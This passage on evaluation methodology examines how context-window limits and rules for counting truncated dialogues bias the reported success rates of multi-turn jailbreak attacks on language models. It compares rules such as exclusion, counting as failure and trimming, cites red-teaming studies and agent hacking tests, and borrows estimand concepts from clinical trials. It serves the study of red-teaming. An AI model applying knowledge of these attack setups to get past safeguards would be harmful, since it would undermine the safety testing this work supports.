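| What comes before the request | Turns, including the request | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 200 |
| A long harmless text in the same message | 1 | 20,000 |
| Twenty turns of harmless chat | 21 | 20,000 |
| Twenty turns of the attack | 21 | 20,000 |

Each row changes one thing from the row above. If the attack success rate jumps in the second row, tokens are the likely cause. A jump in the third row points to the number of turns, and a jump in the fourth points to the adversarial content.

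The padding should resemble ordinary chat, and the tester should use several different samples of it because the type of text affects the results. The judge's input also has to stay the same, since a change in the judge's behavior could otherwise look like a change in the target's. Hadeliya and colleagues had their judges ignore the padding.

#### The same dialogue under two configured limits

Model B's planned 30 turns need 47,600 tokens. The tester could run them once with a limit of 32,000 tokens and once with a limit of 64,000. Up to turn 19, the target receives identical text in both runs, so any difference between the runs is due to chance. From turn 20, the software shortens only the dialogue with the 32,000-token limit.

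If the results separate at turn 20, the limit is responsible. If they keep falling together, something else that grows with the dialogue is causing the decline. This comparison is also the simplest check for Salmani and Lewis's long dialogues.

The test can't show whether a model gets worse near its maximum context length, because nobody can change that maximum without changing the model. Testers can compare models with different maximums. A decline at the same number of tokens in each would suggest that length matters, while a decline at the same share of the window would suggest that closeness to the limit matters. Models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence.

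#### Removing and restoring one message

Under the higher limit, the tester replaces one message that the lower limit would have cut, such as an early refusal, with neutral text of the same length. The tester then restores the message to its original position.

If the attack success rate rises when the tester removes the message and returns to its old level when the tester restores it, the target was relying on that message. *Governance Decay* used the same logic when it put a lost rule back into a summary. If removing this one message reproduces the whole gap between the two limits, the limit probably changed the result by dropping that message. If nothing changes, the tester should try removing other messages, or several together, since one refusal may make another redundant.

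The position matters. Restoring a refusal just before the final request would also make it more recent, which could strengthen its effect.

#### Re-inserting the system prompt

The tester repeats the system prompt just before the final request, under both limits. Suppose the lower limit had removed the original prompt and the attack success rates at turn 25 were as follows:

| Configured limit | Prompt not repeated | Prompt repeated |
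|---|---|---|
| 64,000 tokens, nothing removed | 40% | 38% |
| 32,000 tokens, prompt removed | 60% | 39% |

In this made-up example, the lower limit adds 20 percentage points to the attack success rate, and repeating the system prompt removes almost all of them, so the missing prompt explains the gap. Repeating the prompt has almost no effect when the original is still in context, so distance from the prompt isn't the problem. The remaining attacks succeed for some other reason.

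If the first row had instead fallen from 40% to 20%, the prompt would have lost influence without being removed. To confirm that, the tester needs a version with neutral text of the same length in the same place, because any interruption might disrupt the attack, whatever it contains.

#### Effects that don't add up

The effects of the limit, the number of tokens and the attacker's messages may depend on each other, so a tester may not be able to attribute, say, 20 points to the first, 10 to the second and 15 to the third. For example, losing an operator's rule might have no effect in a harmless chat but a large effect after twenty turns of pressure. A tester who starts with the short, harmless version and changes one thing at a time would miss this, so at least some of the tests should combine two changes.

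These comparisons also need about 390 independent replies per version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an attack success rate of 40% from one of 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Replies to the same saved dialogue are all affected by its particular wording and content, so they count for less than independent ones. Four replies to each of a hundred dialogues would therefore be more convincing than four hundred replies to a single dialogue.

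## What evaluators do with dialogues that hit the limit

Evaluators need to plan for the context limit. Otherwise, they may discover it only when the results show that some dialogues stopped early. They then have to decide how to count those dialogues, and that choice can change the attack success rate (ASR) by many percentage points.

### Seven rules for the same hundred dialogues

Suppose a tester runs 100 dialogues against one model with a turn budget of 30, and ends each dialogue at the first unsafe reply. The attack succeeds in 40 of them. Another 35 use all thirty turns without an unsafe reply. The remaining 25 contain no unsafe reply either, but they run out of room somewhere after turn 15. The tester could apply any of these rules:

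| Rule | Successes counted | Dialogues counted | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the dialogue | 40 | 75 | 53% |
| Exclude the model | none | none | no rate |
| Count the run as a failed attack | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Score the last reply that fitted | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Trim the dialogue and retry | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Lower the turn budget to 15 | 28 | 100 | 28% |
| Record nothing | 40 | 75 or 100 | 53% or 40% |

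The trimming row assumes that 10 of the 25 attacks succeed after the software trims the dialogue. The lower-budget row assumes that 28 of the 40 successes came within the first 15 turns.

Few papers on multi-turn attacks seem to state which rule they follow for dialogues that hit the limit. The clearest rule comes from a test of agents. Several of the other examples below involve runs that lost turns for a reason other than the length limit, but the arithmetic is the same.

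### Leaving out the dialogue or the model

Excluding a dialogue that hits the limit removes it from the denominator of the attack success rate, and from the numerator too if the attack had already succeeded. This avoids guessing how the attack would have ended. But it can bias the rate, because the dialogues that hit the limit are not a random sample of those that began.

Exclusion can change a result completely. Wan (2026), in *VAST*, tested whether AI agents could break into deliberately vulnerable practice servers. The agent is the attacker here, so a high score means a capable agent and not an unsafe chatbot. In some episodes, xAI's Grok 4.7 stopped on its first turn without sending the server a single request:

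| Instructions given to Grok 4.7 | Solved, out of 30 | Episodes with no request | Rate over all 30 | Rate without those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra guidance | 5 | 13 | 17% | 29% |
| Full guide to the server's procedure | 23 | 7 | 77% | 100% |

Wan keeps these episodes in the denominator and reports their number separately, so a reader can work out either rate. The 77% rate measures how often the agent does the job, while the 23 out of 23 measures whether it can do the job once it starts.

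It also matters when the tester chooses the rule. Wan removed one task and its 18 episodes from the analysis after the runs, because an audit found that the task didn't contain the weakness it was supposed to. The audit examined the task's code and not the models' scores, and Wan left the original result files unchanged, which helps protect against the suspicion of picking convenient results. A tester who excludes dialogues that overflowed can get similar protection by writing the rule down before seeing any labels.

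An exclusion rule can also apply to a single turn. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used three judge models to score each reply from 1 to 5. If a score falls outside that range, "the round is excluded from aggregate statistics". The paper reports that no round needed excluding. A paper on long dialogues could likewise state in one sentence whether it excluded any rounds because of overflow.

Some exclusions change what the rate measures. In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tried to jailbreak a model with one question, then asked it further harmful questions in the same conversation. They asked unrelated questions whether or not the first attack had worked, but asked related ones only after a success, because a follow-up needs an earlier answer to build on.

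With an attack called GCG, the average success rate on the second turn across 15 models was 21% for unrelated questions and 55% for related ones. The questions and judges also differed, which may explain part of the gap. The 55% covers only conversations in which the attack had already succeeded once, so it isn't the chance that a new attack succeeds within two turns.

A tester might exclude a model entirely, and report no rate for it, when its context window can't hold the planned dialogue, because any rate would come from a shorter attack than the other models faced. This seems reasonable if most of the model's runs overflow, but wasteful if only one in a hundred does.

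Dropping a model also changes averages across models. If three models have rates of 60%, 50% and 10%, dropping the third raises the average from 40% to 55%. Hadeliya and colleagues avoided this by keeping GPT-5 in their study and testing it with a shorter maximum input.

### Counting the run as a failed attack

This rule counts a dialogue that hits the limit as a failed attack, because the attacker tried to get an unsafe reply and didn't get one. The dialogue stays in the denominator of the attack success rate and adds nothing to the numerator. If the real product also ends a conversation when its window is full, a real attacker would be stopped at the same point, so the rate is accurate for that product.

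The drawback is that one label now covers two different results. Refusing for thirty turns is stronger evidence of a target's robustness than refusing for nineteen before the software stopped the test.

*ADVERSA* shows how this can make a model look safer than it is. Owiredu-Ashley ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, with five harmful objectives for each of three targets. The attacker was a model fine-tuned to write attacks, but it sometimes refused to write one. When that happened, the software logged a refusal, sent nothing to the target and still counted the round.

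All three refusals came in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, two in one and one in another. Both conversations ended without a jailbreak and counted as failed attacks. The attack success rate against Gemini was one in five conversations, or 20%. Excluding the two affected conversations would make it one in three, or 33%. Owiredu-Ashley describes such refusals as "inflating apparent victim resistance".

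The loss was smaller than the paper suggests, though. It reports the loss as 3 of Gemini's 10 possible attack turns, but its results table has Gemini averaging 8.2 rounds over five conversations, for a total of 41, so the loss was about 7%. One conversation ended with a success in round 1, so the other four must have run for all ten rounds. In the two affected conversations, Gemini apparently faced eight and nine attacks instead of ten.

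An ordinary model used as the attacker could end most conversations early by refusing to write attacks. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of these requests. The protocol ends a conversation after two refusals in a row, so if each refusal were independent, about 72% of conversations would end after two rounds without the target receiving anything. The evaluation would still count each of these conversations as one in which the target resisted the attack.

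A context limit reduces exposure more systematically than the attacker's refusals, which could occur anywhere in a conversation. The limit always removes the last turns, so an attack that builds slowly towards a decisive request would lose that request.

A turn budget produces the same kind of failure, but evaluators set that limit deliberately. In an early part of Wan's tests, 32 of the 33 failed episodes ended because the agent had used all its turns, so "failed" nearly always meant "not solved yet". The budgets were also unequal, since the DeepSeek model had 35 turns and the GLM model had 40. Wan later ran a larger comparison in which every model had 40 turns.

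### Scoring the last reply that fitted

A tester can also score the dialogue as if it had been meant to end where it did. This uses only replies that the target really gave. The dialogue stays in the denominator, and the scoring method determines whether it enters the numerator.

Under any-turn scoring, a success before the limit still counts, and a dialogue without one is a failed attack. That is why this rule and the previous one give the same 40% in the table of hundred dialogues. Final-turn scoring is much less stable. Suppose a target gives way at turn 12, refuses from turn 13 to turn 24, and gives way again from turn 25 onwards. The result then depends on where the window fills up:

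| Last turn that fits | Any-turn result | Final-turn result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Failure | Failure |
| 12 | Success | Success |
| 19 | Success | Failure |
| 30 | Success | Success |

As the limit rises, the final-turn result changes three times, while the any-turn result changes only once, because extra turns can add a success but can't remove one.

Targets comply and then return to safe replies often enough to affect evaluation results. Feng and colleagues examined attacks that had succeeded at some turn but counted as failures because the last reply was safe. The loss ranged from 10.9% to 30.8% for SEMA, which writes all its messages in advance, and from 3.9% to 8.4% for TRACE, which reads the target's replies as it goes. The difference makes sense because an attacker that can't read the replies can't tell when it has already succeeded.

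A context limit could reduce or increase these losses. It reduces them if it cuts the dialogue just after the target complies, preserving a success that the rest of the script would have undone, and increases them if it cuts during a later stretch of refusals, when the target has no chance to comply again.

Feng and colleagues' any-turn rate covers up to ten turns, and for shorter dialogues "only the turns actually taken are considered". In their study, dialogues that end early usually do so because the attacker judges the attack successful. If software applied the same rule to a dialogue that exceeded the context limit at turn 4, it would count that dialogue as a complete attempt.

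A graded score preserves slightly more information than a yes or no. On the five-point scale in *ADVERSA*, a 3 means the response gave general information that nobody could act on, and only a 4 or above counts as a jailbreak. A dialogue that had reached a 3 when it hit the limit would count as a failed attack, but the recorded score would show that the target had started to comply.

Sometimes the target's last reply fits within the context limit, but the call needed to score that exchange doesn't. *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which, after each exchange, the software makes a separate call that gives the target the whole dialogue followed by the original harmful question. The judge scores the answer to that question, not the target's reply to the attacker.

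The extra call needs room for one more message and one more reply. With the wordy model B, nineteen turns fit within the limit. If the question were as long as one of the attacker's messages, the check after turn 19 would exceed the limit by 100 tokens, and the dialogue would have nineteen complete exchanges but only eighteen scores. A tester using this method has to decide whether turn 18 or turn 19 counts as the last turn.

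### Trimming and retrying

VAST has the most explicit rule for a full context window. When the server rejects a request for being too long, the software removes the oldest exchange, keeps the opening instructions and the latest messages, and resends the turn. It does this up to eight times. If the request is still too long, the software raises an error and the episode ends without a recorded stop reason.

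Trimming old messages means that no run has to be discarded. Every dialogue can use its full turn budget, the denominator of the success rate stays at the number of attempts, and retries don't count as turns. Many real products also drop old messages, so the result may be closer to what an attacker would face. However, the numerator now includes attacks that succeeded against a shortened history.

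For model B, the software would drop one exchange at turn 20 and one more at each later turn, for a total of eleven by turn 30. It would never need a second retry, since dropping an exchange frees 1,550 tokens and the request is only 100 tokens over the limit. Eight retries would free 12,400 tokens, so they would fail only if a single message was enormous, such as a long document or a large tool result.

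The rule's effect depends on how often it applies. In a separate part of the study, Wan tested small open models in 231 episodes with a 16,384-token window and similar trimming. The software trimmed only one episode, in which the agent failed the task, so trimming could have changed at most one result.

With a count like that, a reader doesn't need to worry about the limit. If the software had trimmed 100 of the 231 episodes, the overall rate would mix two kinds of test, so the tester should report trimmed and untrimmed episodes separately.

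### Keeping the dialogue short

Evaluators can avoid the problem by allowing so few turns that no dialogue reaches the limit. Every target then faces the same number of attacks with the full dialogue in context, and the denominator needs no adjustment, but the numerator can only include attacks that succeed within those few turns. GOAT's five-turn cap is an example of this approach.

*ADVERSA* comes close to proving that the attacker's context window never overflowed. It reports the three numbers a reader needs to check this: a window of 131,072 tokens, a maximum of 512 tokens per attacker message and a limit of ten rounds. Not counting the attacker's instructions, the target's replies would have to average nearly 14,000 tokens to fill the window.

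In MUSE, a dialogue continues until the target gives a sufficiently unsafe answer or the dialogue reaches a maximum number of turns. The obvious argument for a low maximum is that if an attack's success rate stops rising after three to five turns, a cap of five misses very few successful attacks.

That might well hold for MUSE's own attack, which uses a tree search. It tries many different conversations for the same question and puts more effort into the promising ones. A short cap hinders such an attack less, because the attacker can start again on another path.

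The four successes in *ADVERSA* came after 1.25 rounds on average, which favours short caps, although four are too few to settle anything. The argument for short caps is weaker for slower attacks. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, CoA depended heavily on a large budget while Crescendo didn't, and some of Wei and colleagues' failed attacks succeeded once they had more than five turns. So if one attack's success rate levels off, that doesn't justify the same cap for another.

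A tester can check how a shorter limit would change the results without rerunning the test. In one set of Wan's tests, agents solved 88 of 126 episodes within 40 turns. When Wan rescored the same episodes as if they had ended at turn 22, the number fell to 78, a drop of 8 percentage points. The same method would work for a jailbreak test if the longest dialogues fit in the context window.

Evaluators can also limit an attacker in ways other than capping turns. Zhang and colleagues separately fix the number of turns, retries, interactions with the target and attack strategies. An attacker that returns to an earlier turn and tries another message gets a new chance without making the dialogue longer. A ten-turn conversation can therefore involve fifty interactions, so an attack with a low turn budget isn't necessarily weak.

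Yang and colleagues describe the opposite approach, in which follow-up questions could continue for many turns, "depending on the context window of the target". A model with a larger window would then get a longer test. For a dialogue like model B's, a 4,096-token window holds one turn and a 128,000-token window holds 81.

That is a fair description of the danger for a single product, since its users really can go on for that long. It would be a poor rule for ranking models, because a model could rank higher just by having a smaller context window. It hardly affected this study, because the main results cover two turns and the later tests go up to five.

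### Recording nothing

The last rule is usually applied by accident. The dialogue stops, the software doesn't save the reason, and whoever calculates the success rate can't tell that the limit was involved. The run counts as a failed attack if they divide successes by all the dialogues that started, but is left out if they average only over dialogues with a final label. In the table of a hundred dialogues, the first method would give a rate of 40% and the second 53%.

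Saving a separate stop reason for overflow adds only one word per dialogue and lets the tester count how often overflow happens. The label may not seem worth the trouble if overflow is extremely unlikely, but the tester needs the count to know that it is.

VAST has three stop reasons: the model finished, it ran out of turns, or it ran out of requests. Wan discloses that an episode that still doesn't fit after eight retries gets none of them. In the comparison that included Grok 4.7, the published totals show that all 90 episodes in each of the three conditions either finished or ran out of turns, so no reported episode ended without a stop reason. However, Wan repeated episodes that hit server errors and kept the last run without a server error, so repeats may have replaced some episodes that overflowed.

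Even a recorded stop reason may not show why a dialogue ended. VAST applies the label "finished" both when a model refuses on safety grounds and when it treats the task as complete. More seriously, the software that labels failures mislabeled agents that had sent no requests. When it found no error message from the server, it inferred where an agent had gone wrong from the steps the agent had taken. These agents had taken none, so the software recorded that they had missed a hidden stage of the task. Wan noticed this and separated those episodes by hand.

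The same thing could easily happen in a jailbreak test. If dialogues without an unsafe reply are labeled "resisted" by default, a dialogue that broke off at turn 19 counts as resistance, and so does one in which the target never received a message.

### How often papers report truncation

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) has the best figures on how researchers handle truncation. Fifteen researchers reviewed 72 papers that used language models in security research, published in 2023 and 2024 at eight leading security and software engineering conferences. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine common mistakes, including context truncation, in which the software cuts the input because the model's context window is too small for the task.

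| Context truncation | Papers | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Present throughout | 14 | 6 |
| Present in part of the work | 4 | 4 |
| Likely, but without explicit evidence | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 10 |

A third of the papers (24) were affected, and 14 of those didn't discuss it. Another passage in the paper gives the affected share as 28%. Leaving out the four partly affected papers produces that figure, which may explain the difference.

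Papers affected by truncation discussed it in 42% of cases, which is fairly good by the standards of the field. Across all nine mistakes, the affected papers discussed only 16% of cases. No paper discussed the most common mistake, failing to identify the exact version of the model.

The case study in *Chasing Shadows* is about computer code. Eight of the 15 papers on finding security flaws used at least one model that could read at most 512 tokens. In three widely used datasets, about half of the flawed functions are longer than that. In one example, the line that causes the flaw comes after the cut, so the model could not find it. Evertz and colleagues measured how many functions would lose text, but not how much the scores would change if the models could read the whole functions.

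These figures don't show how often long adversarial dialogues overflow the context window. About half of the 72 papers used language models for tasks such as finding flaws in code, where 512-token windows were still common, and the sample ends before most of the multi-turn studies discussed here. Windows are much larger now, which should make truncation rarer. However, readers can look up the length of a function in a public dataset, whereas they can't reconstruct the length of a dialogue that researchers don't report, because it depends on what the target and attacker wrote in that run.

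## How these rules bias the reported success rate

A rule for scoring dialogues that hit the limit can be badly wrong for some questions even if it is right for others. Suppose a company's chatbot ends every conversation at 32,000 tokens, and 100 test dialogues stop there without an unsafe reply. Those 100 attacks failed if the company wants to know how often attackers will succeed against this chatbot, but their outcome is unknown if it wants to know how well the model resists attacks in long conversations.

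These two questions have different estimands. One is the attack success rate (ASR) in the deployed system, including its context limit. The other is the ASR the attacks would have reached if every dialogue could have continued to the end of its turn budget. An operator deciding whether to release the chatbot probably needs the deployed rate. A researcher comparing two models' safety training needs the other rate, as does a customer who plans to run the model with a larger context window.

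Counting overflowed dialogues as failed attacks gives the attack success rate in deployment only if the test handles the context limit exactly as the product does. A test that stops at 8,192 tokens is poor evidence about a product that trims old messages at 200,000. Chouldechova and colleagues treat settings such as the system prompt and the maximum number of tokens as part of the target system, which implies that changing the limit changes the system being measured.

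### How clinical trials handle interrupted treatment

Medical researchers have faced this problem for much longer. A patient in a three-year trial may stop taking the drug, switch to another one or die before the final measurement. The standard guidance is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually known as E9(R1), from ICH, an international council that sets common standards for testing medicines. E9(R1) calls these intercurrent events, meaning events after the start of treatment that affect how to interpret a measurement or whether it exists.

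ICH describes five strategies for handling them. It wrote them for medicines, but each has a counterpart in a dialogue test:

| Strategy | Medical example | Counterpart when a dialogue overflows |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the final measurement whether or not the patient took extra medication | Trim or summarise the history, continue, and score the result as usual |
| Composite | Count a patient who stops because of side effects as not successfully treated | Count the dialogue as a failed attack |
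| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome if extra medication had not been available | Estimate the outcome if the dialogue had been able to continue |
| While on treatment | Measure symptoms up to the time of death | Score only the turns that fitted |
| Principal stratum | Look only at patients who would tolerate the drug | Look only at attacks that would fit with every model in the comparison |

The treatment policy strategy needs a measurement after the event, so it generally can't handle events such as death. It also can't handle a rejected request if the software has no way to shorten the dialogue and continue.

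The composite and while-on-treatment strategies give the same any-turn ASR. But ICH recommends reporting when the events occurred alongside a while-on-treatment result, and asks for particular care when the events differ between the groups being compared. A tester following this advice would report that one model faced nineteen turns and another thirty.

The hypothetical strategy requires evaluators to specify what would have let the dialogue continue. The model could have had a larger window or written shorter replies, or the software could have summarised the history, and each scenario could produce a different success rate. The simplest scenario is a limit large enough for the whole dialogue, with nothing else changed.

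Excluding overflowed dialogues means comparing models on different sets of attacks, because the attacks that fit in the context window with a terse model aren't the same as those that fit with a wordy one. This makes it different from the principal stratum strategy, which it resembles. The equivalent in a drug trial would be to compare patients who tolerated one drug with patients who tolerated the other. That comparison assumes that whether a patient tolerates a drug doesn't depend on which drug it is, which ICH calls "very difficult to justify".

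ICH also separates intercurrent events from missing data. If a trial closes before a patient's outcome is known, nothing has happened to the patient, and the outcome is missing. By the same logic, reaching a context limit that is part of the product is an event in the dialogue, whereas reaching one that exists only because the tester left Ollama's context length at 4,096 tokens is more like a trial closing early.

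ICH wants researchers to choose the estimand first and then design the trial and the analysis around it. If a tester accepts whatever the evaluation code does at overflow, that behavior determines the estimand.

The choice of how to count unfinished answers can matter even in a simple maths test. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in models' reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B ran out of tokens on 8.6% of one set of problems. Its error rate was 31.2% on the problems it finished, and 37.1% when the unfinished ones were counted as wrong. The higher figure measures the performance of the whole system, not just of the model when it finishes an answer.

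Tripling the token budget in a calibration run still left 37% of the truncated problems unfinished. The paper concludes that these answers don't terminate and aren't just long, although the other 63% presumably did finish. If an answer would never end, the hypothetical strategy has no outcome to estimate, and counting it as a failure may be the only sensible choice.

### Two formulas for the bias

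Suppose the tester wants the rate the attacks would have reached with enough room. The bias then depends on three numbers:

- p is the share of dialogues that overflow.
- c is the success rate among the dialogues that don't overflow.
- o is the success rate the overflowing dialogues would have reached.

The true rate is the average of c and o, weighted by the share of dialogues in each group:

true rate = (1 − p)c + po

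A tester who excludes the overflowing dialogues reports c. The bias is the reported rate minus the true rate:

c − [(1 − p)c + po] = p(c − o)

A tester who counts the overflowing dialogues as failed attacks reports (1 − p)c, because they stay in the denominator and add no successes. The bias is then:

(1 − p)c − [(1 − p)c + po] = −po

Counting dialogues that overflow the context window as failed attacks can only make the model look safer than it is, because some of them might have succeeded if they had continued. Excluding these dialogues makes the model look safer if they would have succeeded more often than the others, and less safe if they would have succeeded less often.

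Exclusion has the larger error when c is more than twice o, and counting failures does when c is less than twice o.

The tester knows p and c but not o. The two rules give rates that differ by pc, which anyone can calculate from published counts. If o is larger than c, the true rate is higher than both.

Trimming and retrying replaces the unknown outcomes with outcomes from shortened dialogues. If the attack succeeds in a share o′ of these dialogues, the bias is p(o′ − o). The bias could be positive or negative, since dropping earlier messages can help or hurt an attack.

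Running more dialogues doesn't reduce any of these biases. It only narrows the margin of error around the wrong number.

Reducing p does help. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a test of how models reason about preferences, a model's answer was cut off on 92 of 4,320 tasks. Accuracy was 85.36% without the truncated tasks and 83.54% with them counted as wrong. Because p was only about 2%, excluding those tasks couldn't have overstated accuracy by more than 1.8 percentage points, even if the model would have got all of them wrong.

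### When dialogues end at the first success

Suppose a tester runs 200 dialogues and ends each one at the first unsafe reply. The attack succeeds in 60 of them. Another 40 reach the turn budget without an unsafe reply, and 100 overflow the context window without one. With a longer window, 30 of those 100 attacks would have succeeded.

| Rule | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the overflowing dialogues | 60 / 100 | 60% |
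| Count them as failed attacks | 60 / 200 | 30% |
| True rate with enough room | 90 / 200 | 45% |

In the notation above, p is 50%, c is 60% and o is 30%. Excluding the affected dialogues overstates the success rate by 15 percentage points, and counting them as failures understates it by 15 points. The errors are the same size because c happens to be twice o.

Excluding dialogues that fill the context window overstates the success rate because a successful attack ends the dialogue, often before the window is full. With enough room, 90 of the 200 attacks would have succeeded and 110 would have failed. Exclusion removes a third of the successes (30 of 90) but almost two-thirds of the failures (70 of 110).

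The bias can be extreme even when the target behaves normally. With model B, the wordier of the two models invented earlier, every dialogue overflows if the attack hasn't succeeded by turn 19. Excluding the overflows therefore leaves only successes, and the reported ASR is 100%. Counting them as failures gives 44%, and the true rate is 60%.

The 149 out of 149 success rate in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* arises in the same way, because every run without a success had exceeded the context limit.

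### When compliance fills the window

If dialogues continue after an unsafe reply, exclusion can have the opposite bias. Suppose every dialogue is planned for 50 exchanges, the judge scores only the final reply, and the limit is 32,768 tokens. An exchange takes 180 tokens if the target refuses and 800 if it complies, since a full answer is usually longer than a refusal. The 200 dialogues fall into three groups:

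| Target's behaviour | Dialogues | Tokens needed | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never complies | 120 | 50 × 180 = 9,000 | Yes |
| Complies after exchange 25 | 40 | 25 × 180 + 25 × 800 = 24,500 | Yes |
| Complies after exchange 5 | 40 | 5 × 180 + 45 × 800 = 36,900 | No |

If the targets that began complying would have kept complying, the true rate is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Excluding the overflowing dialogues leaves 40 successes out of 160, or 25%. Counting them as failed attacks lowers the rate further, to 40 out of 200, or 20%. Here p is 20%, c is 25% and o is 100%, so the true rate is higher than both reported rates.

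Excluding dialogues that overflow the context window removes exactly those in which the target's safeguards failed earliest. Each of these dialogues overflows at exchange 45, after the target has complied 39 times in a row. Scoring the last reply that fit would have given the correct success rate of 40%.

The bias grows if the target starts complying sooner. With these message lengths, a dialogue overflows whenever the target starts complying after exchange 11 or earlier. If all 80 compliant dialogues had overflowed this way, excluding them would have removed every success, and the reported ASR would have been 0%, a perfect score for a less safe model.

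This example assumes the target keeps complying through the last six exchanges. Feng and colleagues found targets sometimes return to safe replies after complying. If some did so here, the true final-turn rate would be below 40%, and scoring the last reply that fit within the context limit would overstate it.

The likely direction of the bias therefore depends on the stopping rule. If a dialogue ends at the first success, the dialogues that overflow are those in which the target has resisted, so excluding them tends to make the target look less safe. If the dialogue continues after a success, as in Salmani and Lewis's tests, long compliant answers can cause the overflow, and excluding those dialogues can make the target look safer.

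### A ranking that depends on the rule

The bias in a comparison between two models is the difference between their individual biases. It cancels if the biases are equal, but there's no reason to expect them to be equal when one model exceeds its context limit more often than the other.

Suppose an attack succeeds in 50 of 200 dialogues against model X, and none of the 200 overflow. Of 200 dialogues against a wordier model Y, the same attack succeeds in 40, 60 reach the turn budget without success, and 100 overflow.

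| Rule | Model X | Model Y | Model that looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the overflowing dialogues | 25% | 40% | X |
| Count them as failed attacks | 25% | 20% | Y |

Both rules use every dialogue with model X, so its success rate is the same under both. A developer could wait for the results, pick the rule that favours their preferred model and still report every number accurately.

Which model is safer depends on the 100 overflowing dialogues. Model Y's true rate is 20% plus half of o, so the two models are equally safe if o is 10%, meaning that 10 of the 100 attacks would have succeeded. If more would have succeeded, Y is more vulnerable. The attack succeeded in 40% of Y's other dialogues, which makes 10% look low. But the overflowing dialogues had already gone many turns without a success, so the chance of a later one may well have been smaller.

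The same problem affects comparing one model before and after a new safeguard. If the safeguard makes the model explain its refusals at length, its dialogues will overflow sooner. Researchers who count those dialogues as failed attacks would credit the safeguard with an improvement that came from the longer replies. ICH warns researchers not to mistake a difference in the length of observation for an effect of the treatment.

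A change of rule did alter a real ranking outside safety. Li and Huang (2026), in *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*, tested six models on 2,492 multiple-choice questions about Bazi, a traditional Chinese form of fortune-telling. Some replies contained no valid answer. The top three models scored as follows:

| Model | Invalid replies | Accuracy, invalid counted as wrong | Accuracy, invalid excluded |
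|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 4.98% | 75.56% | 79.52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.24% | 75.08% | 75.26% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 5.98% | 74.84% | 79.60% |

Excluding invalid replies moves Qwen from third place to first and GLM from second to third. A small share of invalid replies was enough to change the order because the three models' scores were so close under the first rule. Li and Huang found no significant difference between the models on the original set of 3,000 questions, so neither ranking deserves much weight. The invalid replies weren't cut off by a token limit, but the arithmetic would have been the same if they had been.

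### When the missing results differ from the rest

Exclusion gives the right answer if c and o are equal, which depends on why the results are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases:

- Results are missing completely at random if nothing about a dialogue affects whether its result is missing. A power cut that destroys a random tenth of the runs would be an example. Exclusion then costs some precision but adds no bias.
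- Results are missing at random if the chance of losing one depends only on things the tester recorded. Among dialogues with the same recorded history, the ones with missing results would have succeeded as often as the others.
- Results are missing not at random if the outcomes still differ after the tester has taken everything recorded into account.

Simply excluding invalid replies can bias the results even when they are "missing at random", so the term is misleading. In Li and Huang's test, 258 of the 306 invalid replies were to questions that required the model to interpret a particular case. These questions were harder and made up only 42% of the set, so excluding the invalid replies makes the test easier.

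If the invalid replies were random within each type of question, the tester can correct the score by calculating the accuracy for each type separately, then weighting the two figures by the original number of questions of each type. This lowers Kimi's score from 79.5% to about 79.0% and Qwen's from 79.6% to about 79.2%.

In the example where dialogues stopped at the first success, the results could also be missing at random. Suppose all 100 overflowing dialogues stopped after turn 15, and 17 of the 60 successes came later than that. Those 17 dialogues and the 40 that reached the turn budget all continued past turn 15 after fifteen safe replies. The attack succeeded in 17 of these 57 dialogues, or 30%.

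That matches the 30 out of 100 among the overflowing dialogues. A tester who didn't know the second number could estimate it from the first, as survival methods do. For model B, the tester would have no data to estimate from, because no dialogue continues past turn 19.

In the example with 50 exchanges, whether the results are missing at random depends on which labels the tester saved. If the tester saved only a final label for each dialogue, the results are missing not at random, because the target's compliance made the dialogue overflow. If the tester saved a label for every reply, the labels show that the target had been complying since exchange 6. The tester still has to assume that the target would have kept complying, because every dialogue in which it complied that early exceeds the limit.

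The last reply before the limit can be missing because of its content. Suppose the window has room for 350 more tokens, a refusal takes 100 and a full answer takes 1,400. Every refusal will finish and every full answer will be cut off. If the target would comply in 30 of 100 such dialogues, excluding the unfinished replies leaves only the 70 refusals, so the measured share of unsafe replies is 0% rather than 30%. Records of the earlier turns could not correct this error, but a judge might recognise compliance from the first 350 tokens.

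ICH considers it often implausible that patients who stop treatment and leave no further data have similar outcomes to patients who continue. The same caution seems right for dialogues that overflow the context window, because reply length affects whether a dialogue fits and is also related to whether the target complies. "Missing at random" is always an assumption, because the recorded data can't rule out that missingness also depends on something unrecorded.

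### Cut-off replies in a formatting test

A test with no attacker illustrates how unevenly exclusion can affect different models. In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) gave nine models 4,179 prompts that mostly asked for documents in Markdown, the plain-text format chatbots use for headings and blocks of code. They checked whether the models marked the beginning and end of each code block correctly.

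One study excluded every reply that reached a cap of 7,168 tokens. The cap applies to a single reply and not to a whole conversation, so reaching it isn't context overflow, but excluding those replies creates a similar statistical problem.

The rule removed 503 (12.0%) of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies, one of Claude Sonnet 4's, and none of GPT-4o's. Gemini wrote two to three times as much for the same prompts, and it sometimes repeated a single character until it reached the cap.

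Lee and Kang had a good reason not to score the cut-off replies as they stood, because a reply that breaks off inside a code block lacks the closing mark, and the cap would have caused the error they were looking for.

Excluding replies that hit the cap changed which prompts Gemini's score covers. In the main part of the test, which included prompts about the programming languages Go and Shell, the cap removed 26.1% of its replies about Go and 2.2% of those about Shell. If the missing replies were random within each language, the tester could correct for this by weighting the languages equally. That wouldn't be enough if longer replies also contained more code blocks, and therefore more chances to make a mistake.

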